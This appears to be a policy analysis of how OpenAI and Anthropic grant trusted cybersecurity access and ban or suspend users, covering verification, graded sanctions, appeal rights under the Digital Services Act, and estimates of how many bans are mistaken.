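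An individual who wants OpenAI's trusted access shows a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that stores the login credential. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a real person to the account and the key keeps other people from taking it over later. Members without a key can still use ChatGPT, but their accounts return to standard access.

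Blue and Red differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests with safeguards outside the model, and the model may also refuse by itself. When OpenAI introduced Blue, it removed the outside screening for approved users but kept the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models responded to requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test uses only requests of the kind Red is meant for, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

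Blue users also wait longer for looser safeguards on new models. They get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI therefore asks for more proof for more capable models.

Some controls remain after approval. Customers have to enable the looser safeguards themselves, and OpenAI warned approved users in August 2026 that the system might still block, slow or reroute requests that looked dangerous or too ambiguous. Approved users could ask support to look into a mistaken block, but the programme offered no retry or appeal to people who had failed verification.

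OpenAI's terms for trusted access also require businesses to keep their information accurate and to report any suspected misuse at once. OpenAI can demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend or end trusted access without a refund. Ending trusted access removes the extra capability, which is a smaller loss than losing the whole account.

Anthropic's requirements also rise with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without any of the usual industry accreditations can apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

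Anthropic loosens safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users, to a degree that depends on their tier. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), outside organisations can now also get the Mythos version of its strongest model by applying through either the cybersecurity programme or a similar one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about biological viruses has no more access than anyone else.

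Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data and to allow human review of automated flags. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access. Rejected applicants can still use the general models and any lower tier they qualify for, and can reapply after seven days.

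Besides the applicant's honesty, Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest researcher can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. These criteria are relevant to the expected harm, because someone else might use what the researcher obtained, but they are harder to apply objectively than an ID check.

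Identity checks can reduce mistaken sanctions by changing the base rate. Suppose 1 in 100,000 verified users were abusive, a tenth of the rate among all users in the opening example. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, a flag on a verified account would mean a 0.9% chance of abuse instead of 8.7%. That is below the 1.4% needed to justify a restriction, so the company should ignore the flag, even though the same conversation can justify restricting an unknown user.

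But verified users also get stronger tools, so an abuser among them could do more damage. If the harm were ten times as large and a restriction still prevented 70% of it, the lower limit would fall to about 0.14%, and the flag on the verified account would again justify a restriction. This is a good reason to keep monitoring trusted users, as both companies do. The argument also depends on verification making abuse rarer, which dishonest professionals and attackers with stolen identities can prevent.

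### Grading by behaviour

An identity check happens at one moment, but an account's conduct can change the estimate of risk from week to week. Under a graded system, the company can apply a mild measure after the first flag and then watch what the user does. A banned account produces no further evidence, except perhaps through an appeal.

The opening example shows how this might work, again with invented numbers. The detector has flagged 9,500 abusive accounts and about 99,990 legitimate ones, and the company restricts them all. Suppose that over the next month it flags 95% of the abusers again, along with 20% of the legitimate users, who are still doing the work that caused the first false flag. About 31% of the accounts with two flags are abusive, so the restriction should stay. If the same proportion of each group receives a third flag, the share rises to about 68%, and a ban becomes the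 option with the least expected harm.

The accounts without a second flag include only 475 abusers and about 80,000 legitimate users. Each therefore has about a 0.6% chance of belonging to an abuser, and the company should lift the restriction on them. Most wrongly flagged users would then regain normal access within a month.

How much a repeated flag proves depends on what causes false flags. If they were purely random, with a 0.1% chance each time, a second flag would raise the probability of abuse to nearly 99%. But penetration testers and thriller writers are likely to be flagged again because they keep doing the work that triggered the first flag. A company that treated each flag as independent evidence would ban everyone with two, and in this example 69% of those people would be legitimate users. Even waiting for a third flag would lead to about 4,000 mistaken bans. As with human review,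 new evidence such as an identity check would help more than another flag.

A company that grades its responses by behaviour also gives real abusers more chances. Some will stop until the restriction ends, and others will use each warning to learn what triggers the detector. The example assumes that 95% of the abusers continue openly, but a professional criminal group might not. The risk depends on what the account can do in the meantime. An abuser gains little by waiting if the restriction has removed the dangerous capabilities, but one who receives only a warning loses nothing and can continue at once.

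For the most serious conduct, such as uploading a known image of child sexual abuse, one clear violation may still be enough for a ban. Graded sanctions are most useful in ambiguous cases, such as dual-use work and fiction.

The three kinds of grading lead to different mistakes, so a company can use one to limit the damage from another. A broad filter on requests is easier to justify if wrongly blocked professionals can verify themselves and get past it. Anthropic, for example, directs people to its verification programme if they have a legitimate defensive purpose and their requests are blocked on Opus as well as Fable. Verification is less risky if the company can withdraw the extra capabilities when a trusted user's behaviour changes. Users who cannot pass verification, or whose field has no such programme, are left with the broad filter.

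## The case for notice, appeal and reversible sanctions

Graded enforcement still produces mistaken bans, and a more careful threshold would reduce them but not eliminate them. If some errors are unavoidable, it makes sense to judge a company partly by how it finds its mistakes and how much it can undo.

To contest a ban, users have to know that they have been banned and why. A thriller writer who is told only that the account broke the rules can't explain that questions about a courthouse were for a novel, because the writer doesn't know which conversation caused the ban. The appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and has no reason to defend it. A deadline limits how long a wrongly banned user waits, and winning the appeal helps the user more if the company has kept the user's chats and refunds the lost subscription time. The length of a suspension should be in proportion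 to the offence. A suspension that ends automatically also restores access to wrongly suspended users who never appeal. An outside body can catch errors that the company has no incentive to find.

### Why a reversible sanction can come earlier

A reversible sanction is one that a company can lift with little lasting loss, because it has preserved the user's data, payments and access. Such a sanction lowers C, the loss from a mistaken sanction, and so the level of suspicion needed to act.

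In the previous section's invented example, a ban prevents 90 units of an abuser's harm and costs a legitimate user 20, so the threshold for banning is 18.2% if the only alternative is to do nothing. Suppose that the user's loss builds up by 1 unit a day until it reaches 20. The company suspends the account, keeps everything in it, and has a person review the case within three days. As in the opening example, reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of the cases against legitimate users and release 10% of the abusers. Ignoring the little harm that the suspension prevents among the abusers they release:

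cost per legitimate user = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.85

harm prevented per abuser = 0.9 × 90 = 81

threshold = 3.85 / (3.85 + 81) = about 4.5%

The company could therefore justify suspending a flagged account, which has an 8.7% chance of abuse, but not banning it. Withholding only the dangerous capabilities would be slightly better, with an expected loss of 3.5 units compared with 5.2 for suspension. Suspension has the lowest expected loss of all the options when the probability of abuse is between about 21% and 64%.

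Most of this advantage disappears if the review is slow. If it took two weeks, the threshold would rise to 15%, and the flag alone would no longer justify a suspension.

It also matters who has to start the review. Suppose the company reviews a suspension only when the user appeals, and that 40% of legitimate users and 10% of abusers appeal. Most suspended legitimate users would then lose the full 20 units, as if they had been banned, and the threshold would be about 13% even with three-day reviews. A company that wants to act early on weak evidence therefore has to review every suspension or let it expire.

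Lifting a suspension does not undo the harm it caused during the appeal. A business whose product depends on a suspended API account may lose its customers on the first day, and restoring the account will not bring them back. But if the AI company leaves access open until it decides the appeal, a fast attack like the data thefts described earlier can continue. When the danger is immediate, the suspension has to start before the appeal, and legitimate users bear the loss until they regain access.

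### The Santa Clara Principles

Human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 as a voluntary standard for companies that moderate what users post. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, endorsed the first version. A coalition including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now then expanded the principles in 2020 and 2021.

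Under the principles, a company should tell users which clause they broke, which content broke it and how the company detected it. The notice should remain available to users who have lost access to their accounts. For appeals, the principles call for review by people "who were not involved in the initial decision" and who know the language and cultural context. Users should be able to submit new information, track the appeal against a stated timeline and receive an answer that explains the decision. The principles treat independent outside review as a long-term goal.

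The coalition also wanted companies to publish how many accounts they restore on appeal and how many they restore on their own initiative. The second number matters because a company that looks for its own mistakes can help people who never appeal.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* turns several of these norms into law. The duties it imposes depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public.

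| Article | What it gives the user | Who must comply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction begins | Hosting services | None due if the company has no contact details, or for deceptive bulk advertising |
| 20 | A free internal complaint, open for at least six months | Online platforms, except small firms | "Timely" handling, with no set number of days |
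| 21 | A choice of certified outside bodies, free or for a nominal fee | Online platforms, except small firms | Outcome not binding; up to 90 days, or 180 for complex cases |
| 23 | A warning before suspension for frequently providing manifestly illegal content | Online platforms, except small firms | Stricter measures possible for serious crimes |

An Article 17 statement must set out the facts the platform relied on, the law or contract term at issue, any use of automation and how to seek redress. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars the platform from leaving those decisions to software alone. This is weaker than the Santa Clara standard because it lets the person who imposed the ban also reject the complaint.

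Article 23 limits suspensions to "a reasonable period of time". When deciding whether to suspend a user, the platform has to consider how much illegal content the user provided, what share of their total content was illegal, how serious it was and, where possible, what the user intended. Considering the share helps to protect heavy users. However, the article does not prohibit permanent bans in general. The preamble (Council of the European Union, 2022) allows platforms to take other measures against misuse and to set stricter ones for crimes such as those involving child sexual abuse material.

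### Which AI bans the Act covers

Lawyers disagree about how a chatbot fits these categories. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and cites Hacker and colleagues for the opposing view that the model, rather than the user, produces the text. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI must give a statement of reasons to any EU user it bans over a private chat.

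The rights to complain (Article 20) and to go to an outside body (Article 21) are harder to claim. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private prompts don't reach the public, and they think conversations shared by link don't either. They think custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can tailor and publish for others, do reach the public. Someone banned over a published GPT therefore has a stronger claim to these rights than someone banned over a private conversation.

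Articles 17 and 20 cover only restrictions that a company imposes because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. They do not seem to cover a ban for opening an account from an unsupported country, since that ban does not depend on anything the user wrote.

In a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". OpenAI must meet extra duties by January 2027 concerning risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. These duties do not include the Act's individual appeal rights, which apply to online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will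 ever designate the chat function separately.

The companies' own reports do not settle the question. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, and its overview does not list them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface, search, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but not the API. In the letter, OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but does not specify which.

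### The comparison with bank accounts

Losing a bank account can also cut someone off from a service they depend on, and the UK has made it harder for banks to close one without explanation. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025), in force since 28 April 2026, require a payment provider to give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract. The provider must give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, explain how to complain, and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an outside body that handles such disputes.

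The rules apply to contracts signed on or after that date, while older contracts keep a two-month notice period. The law firm TLT notes that the rules also cover electronic money accounts and card processing for merchants, and that providers and corporate customers can agree not to apply them.

A provider need not give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it reasonably believes that the customer is using the account to commit offences while dealing with others. It also need not give notice if it cannot complete the required identity checks, or if immigration law, a regulator or a minister requires closure. These exceptions would cover much of what AI companies call misuse, so the UK rules are no precedent for leaving a suspected scammer's access open for 90 days.

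Two other exceptions are more useful as a model. If a customer criminally harasses staff, or opened the account with false information that affected the provider's decision, the provider can skip the 90 days but must still send a notice without delay and give its reasons. An AI company could likewise cut off access at once and still explain why.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal, but their written commitments are loose. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may notify" users with details and reasons, and that it will reverse a measure if an appeal succeeds. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said it "generally" offers an appeal after closing an account and that a person reviews the appeal. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, and its Safeguards team can then investigate further.

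| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a ban | "May" give them | No promise on its appeals page |
| Who reviews the appeal | A person, according to the 2024 report | The Safeguards team |
| Deadline | Aims for 10 business days, longer for complex cases | None given |
| Data after a ban | Not covered on its moderation page | Export available, sometimes restricted |

The 10-day target comes from *The UK Online Safety Act*, OpenAI's page for British users. OpenAI says there that it will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share, so it does not promise to answer every appeal with reasons. Anthropic says on its appeals page that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch.

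Anthropic lets people with banned consumer accounts still log in to export their data or delete the account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which is a milder measure than a ban. A member whose own account is in good standing can then request a review.

Neither company's appeals page promises refunds or a reviewer who had no part in the first decision, and neither mentions an outside body. X's *Digital Services Act* page tells suspended users in the EU that they can take the dispute to a certified settlement body. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to its appeals information but does not mention that option. The omission may reflect doubt about whether Article 21 of the act covers most ChatGPT bans.

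### Evasion, cost and dishonest appeals

The argument for secrecy applies to reasons as well as to warnings. If the notice identifies the conversation that led to the ban, someone who ran twenty scams through one account learns which of them the company noticed. The Digital Services Act leaves companies some discretion over detail, because a statement of reasons need only be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The Santa Clara Principles let a company make exceptions for spam, phishing and malware if it publishes those exceptions. These exceptions suit accounts with strong evidence of organised abuse. When an account has only a single ambiguous flag, an explanation would help an abuser little, but a legitimate user may be unable to appeal properly without one.

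Reviewing appeals also takes much less time than reviewing every ban. At Anthropic's rate of one appeal for every 29 bans, spending five minutes on each appeal would have taken about 33,000 hours in the first half of 2026, compared with 950,000 hours for spending five minutes on every ban. Even half an hour per appeal would have required fewer than 200 full-time staff. But reviewing only appeals leaves mistaken bans in place when users don't appeal. A company could estimate how many mistakes it is missing by checking a random sample of those bans.

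Abusers will appeal too, and some will lie convincingly. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. OpenAI may also act against misuse of its complaints process. These measures deter repeated nuisance appeals, but not one well-prepared false story.

Whether appeals are still worthwhile depends on the harm at stake. In the opening example, the company bans about 5,000 legitimate users and 8,550 abusers. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second appeal, the reviewers see 2,000 legitimate users and 855 abusers. Suppose they restore half of the legitimate users within three days and mistakenly restore a tenth of the abusers. The 1,000 legitimate users avoid 17,000 units of loss, and the 86 or so abusers do about 7,700 units of harm that the bans would have prevented.

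If each abuser could do ten times as much harm, the second figure would be about 77,000 and the appeals would do more harm than good. The company could demand stronger evidence before restoring such accounts, or restore them without their most dangerous capabilities. If removing those capabilities prevented 70% of an abuser's harm, the extra harm from each wrongly restored abuser would fall from 900 units to 200.

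## How many bans are mistaken, and what appeals reveal

The appeals calculation above used invented error rates. The most useful public figures on real bans come from Anthropic, which has reported its bans, appeals and overturns (bans lifted after an appeal) for four half-year periods. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that lead to an overturn. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals.

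### Anthropic's bans and overturns

The two percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts, so they are approximate.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturn rate | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
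| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic does not explain the change. Its systems may have banned more legitimate users, perhaps through a faulty rule whose effects the company later reversed, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts. Either would raise the overturn rate, but only the first would mean that more innocent people had lost their accounts.

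The total may also now include different kinds of bans. In its report for the first half of 2025, Anthropic described bans only as enforcement of its usage policy, which covers misuse. In the next report, it said bans also enforced its consumer and commercial terms and its rule on supported regions. The new wording may describe what the company was already doing, and Anthropic has never broken the total down by reason.

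The mix of reasons for bans matters because proof of address could settle many appeals against location bans, while suspected misuse is harder to disprove. If Anthropic banned far more accounts over location in 2026, overturns could have risen sharply even if its handling of suspected fraud or hacking had not changed.

### Why neither percentage is the error rate

Using 10.6% as the share of bans that were mistaken assumes that the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, while using 0.37% assumes that everyone who did not appeal deserved the ban.

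Banned users who appeal are probably not typical, because someone who has lost years of work has a much stronger reason to contest a ban than a spammer who has lost a disposable account. This tends to make the overturn rate higher than the true error rate. But some legitimate users miss the notice, expect to lose or open another account, so they never appeal and their bans are never overturned.

Appeal reviewers refuse some legitimate users, so the count of overturned bans misses some mistaken ones. They also restore some abusers, so the count includes some bans that were correct.

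Anthropic also does not say whether the overturns in each report concern bans from the same half-year. A user banned in December may appeal and get the account back in March. Some overturns from early 2026 therefore probably concern bans from 2025, and some bans from June 2026 will have led to overturns after the period ended.

Overturns can still put a minimum on the number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each successful appeal is a case in which the company itself concedes an error. If R is the number of overturns and ε is the share of them that are not real concessions, the number of wrong decisions F must satisfy:

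F ≥ (1 − ε)R

The minimum is correct no matter who appeals, but it is less informative if few legitimate users do, because R is then small. With an ε of 20%, Anthropic's figures for early 2026 would imply at least 33,600 mistaken bans, provided that the overturned bans were issued in that period. Agarwal and colleagues treat this condition as essential.

They also leave out overturns that depend on new evidence, because they want to know whether the first decision was right on the evidence then available. That exclusion does not suit a count of mistaken bans. A thriller writer who wins an appeal by sending in a publishing contract was a legitimate user all along, even if the first reviewer could not have known it. The count should exclude only overturns in which the company gave a rule-breaker a second chance or believed a false story.

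The minimum would be more useful if companies set accuracy targets in advance. Suppose Anthropic had promised that no more than 0.3% of its bans would be mistaken. The 42,000 overturns would show that it had missed the target, unless more than about 19% of them were not real concessions of error. A lower count would not show that it had met the target, because a company can reduce its overturns by refusing more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act requires companies to report past accuracy but not to commit to a target.

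### A range for the number of mistaken bans

Estimating the number of mistaken bans from the number of overturns takes three assumptions. Let M be the number of mistaken bans and A the number of appeals. Let q be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, s the share of their appeals that succeed, and w the share of everyone else's appeals that succeed. The overturns then consist of qsM legitimate users and w(A − qM) users who deserved their bans, which gives:

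M = (R − wA) / (q(s − w))

The table applies this formula to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, treating all the appeals and overturns as if they concerned that period's bans. The values of q, s and w are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users who appeal (q) | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Their appeals that succeed (s) | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Other appeals that succeed (w) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
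| Mistaken bans | about 48,000 | about 177,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Share of all bans | 0.4% | 1.6% | 13% |

The highest estimate is about 30 times the lowest, and Anthropic's published figures are compatible with all three.

The result is also sensitive to w. If reviewers restored 10% of the users who deserved their bans, as in the previous section's example, the middle estimate would fall to about 14,000, and about 39,000 of the 42,000 overturns would have gone to people Anthropic had rightly banned. A rate that high is unlikely, at least in 2025, when only about 3% of all appeals succeeded. Reviewers could have restored 10% of the users who deserved their bans that year only if at least two-thirds of the people who appealed were legitimate users and nearly all of those legitimate users lost.

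Mistaken bans can be a small share of all bans and still be a large share of the bans on real people. If 95% of the banned accounts were fake, only 570,000 belonged to real people, and the middle estimate would mean that 31% of those people had done nothing wrong. The high estimate would be impossible, because it exceeds the number of real people banned. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing an estimate of how many banned accounts were fake.

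### What a random audit would add

The most direct way to measure the error rate is to recheck a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. Experienced reviewers should do this without knowing whether the user appealed or what the first reviewer concluded. If they found 16 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true share would probably be between 1.0% and 2.6%, or roughly 110,000 to 290,000 of the bans in early 2026. At half an hour per account, the audit would take 500 hours.

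The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. A company that mostly rechecks its doubtful cases will get a misleading average. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the cases have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true average is 0.5. Auditors check every case in the upper half but only a small share of those in the lower half. If that share were one in ten, the average of the checked cases would be about 0.70.

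Weighting corrects this error. An account that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times, and one that was certain to be selected counts once. A company could therefore check a larger share of the accounts that probably belonged to real people, such as those with a long payment history, and still get an unbiased estimate for all bans.

A larger sample would not help if the auditors repeated the first reviewers' mistakes, as any second reader of the same text might. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board picked 5–10% of its draft opinions at random for quality review, but the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back on remand.

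The missing fact about an AI account is often the user's reason for asking, so the company could ask the sampled users for an explanation and supporting documents before deciding their cases. Some would not reply, and the audit would have to count their cases as unresolved. It would therefore produce a range instead of a single figure, but that range could still be much narrower than the one above.

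A smaller audit could measure the accuracy of appeal decisions. Reviewers would recheck a random sample of successful and rejected appeals without knowing the outcomes. This would give estimates of s and w, but not q, because it would leave out everyone who never appealed.

### Error rates reported under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) interprets this as requiring them to report precision as well as recall, which is the share of violations that a system catches, and explains how to estimate both from random samples. The EU's standard reporting template now includes both figures and the method used to calculate them.

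The template still does not define what counts as an accurate decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that a company can treat every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. Refusing more appeals would then improve its score. A company can also simply describe its safeguards in words.

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 states that trained staff typically review the individual violations that can lead to an account's closure, and that internal experts regularly check their work. The report gives no error rate. It cites a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test, but that does not show how often the model was wrong.

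According to the same report, OpenAI's software records each account's violations and automatically warns the user that the account may be closed. OpenAI says that repeated misuse may lead to closure. The final decision could therefore be disproportionate even if each violation was reviewed accurately.

OpenAI published its 2025 figures in the EU's template. Its accompanying letter says that it counts warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension total includes users who never lost access. If OpenAI takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each one separately. Anthropic's EU report covers only May to December 2025, and Anthropic notes that the template does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. Both reports include only users in the EU and the features that each company considers covered, so they cannot show the error rate for Anthropic's worldwide bans.

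Large social platforms report very high precision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures eight of them reported for the second half of 2025. Seven reported precision of 94% or more, and YouTube reported 86% for user content. Recall varied far more. It was 52% for Facebook and 0.15% for YouTube's user content, while most of the others reported more than 90%.

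These figures cover automated content moderation, so they cannot be read as error rates for account bans. They are also hard to check. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn had reported taking about 4 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained only about 150,000.

### How often social platforms reverse their decisions

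Social platforms reverse a much larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent blogger's compilation of the platforms' reports, gives a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46% and YouTube about 10%. At the blogging service Tumblr, 42% of EU users' appeals succeeded in the same half-year.

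All of these rates combine removed posts with suspended accounts, so they are a poor benchmark for AI bans. The EU's database makes it difficult to separate the two. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that the database has no dedicated field for actions against accounts, so platforms have to file them under "other". Trujillo and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the entries from Meta's platforms were in that category with the label "accounts".

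A low reversal rate can also result from unfounded complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that very large platforms reported for manifestly unfounded complaints. If many of the complaints it received were spam, its reviewers would have been right to reject most of them, and its 10% reversal rate would not show that its original decisions were more accurate than TikTok's.

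A high reversal rate can occur even when few decisions overall are mistaken. TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed its decision in 46% of them, or about 7.1 million. It also reported taking nearly 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative. If all the reversals concerned those actions, TikTok reversed about 2.8% of them.

This is slightly more than the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's reported precision of 97.6%. Reversals should not exceed total errors, so the two figures seem to conflict. The most likely reason is that they cover different decisions, since the precision figure is for automated moderation and complaints can also concern other decisions. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking for such a mismatch before concluding that a platform has misstated its accuracy.

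### What outside bodies have found about account bans

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies certified under the Digital Services Act, reports account suspensions separately. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms from April 2025 to March 2026.

| | Account suspensions | Content removals |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible disputes | More than 5,000 | About 2,000 |
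| Decisions after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 | Nearly 600 |
| Overturned after review | 35% | 52% |

The Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to a suspension. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule in the user's favour by default. It made 7,378 default decisions during the year, more than 70% of its total. A default decision shows that the platform did not supply the evidence, but not that the ban was wrong.

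Counting default decisions as ordinary ones can give a misleading rate. Appeals Centre Europe said in its *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, that it had overturned more than 90% of the account suspensions it decided, many of them by default. The 35% in the later report is a better guide because it includes only cases in which reviewers saw the content.

Even so, 35% is not the share of all bans that are mistaken, because the users chose to complain and the platforms supplied content for under 3% of the eligible cases. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline in May 2026, Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over bans. If platforms are more likely to send evidence when it is strong, the true rate among these disputes would be higher than 35%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about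 eight percentage points.

The Centre also does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Its figures therefore leave out some of the most serious accusations, and cases where an intruder may have broken the rules from someone else's account.

Other outside bodies have reported higher rates for content and accounts combined. The European Commission says that in the first half of 2025 such bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the German body User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. The figure was 72.1% where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that it needed to see, it made 66% of its decisions without the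 necessary information, and nearly all of those decisions favored the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is needed.

These results suggest that platforms' own appeals miss some mistakes. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform changed its decision early, before the body ruled. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta often lifted bans when journalists raised individual cases. Platforms may have reversed some of these decisions after looking at the evidence more carefully, and others to avoid a fee or bad publicity.

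### Complaints about hasty appeals

Some evidence about AI companies' appeals comes from banned users. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes looking up a film connected with a widely reported criminal case. ChatGPT refused to answer, and the next day OpenAI closed the account for "Child Sexualization Activity". The user says OpenAI rejected an appeal within minutes and refused to consider another, while its support staff kept recommending a new appeal.

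This is one person's complaint, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the post does not mention. A person may have read the appeal even though it was rejected within minutes, since a short statement takes little time to read. But a reviewer probably could not have examined much of an account with hundreds of conversations that quickly. OpenAI could answer such complaints in general terms by publishing how long its reviewers spend on appeals and what share of rejected appeals it later finds were valid.

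The user also says they kept the appeal brief because they hadn't been told clearly that it would be their only one. If many legitimate users lose appeals for this reason, their success rate could be well below the 50% assumed in the middle estimate. At 25%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the middle estimate for Anthropic would rise from 177,000 mistaken bans to about 370,000.

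## What mistaken bans and blocks cost

Even an exact count of mistaken bans would not measure the harm they do. The cost rule uses one number, C, for the harm of a mistaken ban, but several parties bear that harm.

| Who bears it | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| The user | Work, saved data, prepaid fees, linked services, reputation |
| The user's organisation | Interrupted products and projects, the expense of moving to another service |
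| The AI company | Subscriptions, support staff's time, customers' trust |
| Third parties | The benefit of work the user can no longer do, such as security repairs |

A company that counts only its own losses will set C too low. In a mistaken block, the company refuses or reroutes a single request and leaves the account open. Each mistaken block usually does much less harm than a mistaken ban, but there can be far more of them.

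### Mistaken and disputed suspensions in 2026

Users' complaints about bans in 2026 often run together events that had different causes.

| Date | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 June | OpenAI suspended some accounts | An unspecified "issue" caused incorrect suspensions |
| 25–26 June | OpenAI cancelled a small number of subscriptions | An error, with no mention of suspended accounts |
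| 23 October | OpenAI banned a security researcher | An incorrect deactivation |
| From 7 November | ChatGPT users complained of sudden bans | None for the bans as a group |
| 28 November | A developer reported losing a Google account | A mistake by systems that look for hijacked accounts |

The first case is the only one in which a company admitted to wrongly suspending a group of accounts. OpenAI did not give the number of accounts or explain the issue in its status notices, so a misuse detector may or may not have been involved. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the notices, dates the start to 13:26 UTC on 5 June. OpenAI declared the problem resolved at 16:09, but at 21:19 it was still finding more affected users. It announced the final fix at 06:16 the next morning. It also had to repair subscriptions and credits, because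 restoring the logins had not fixed them.

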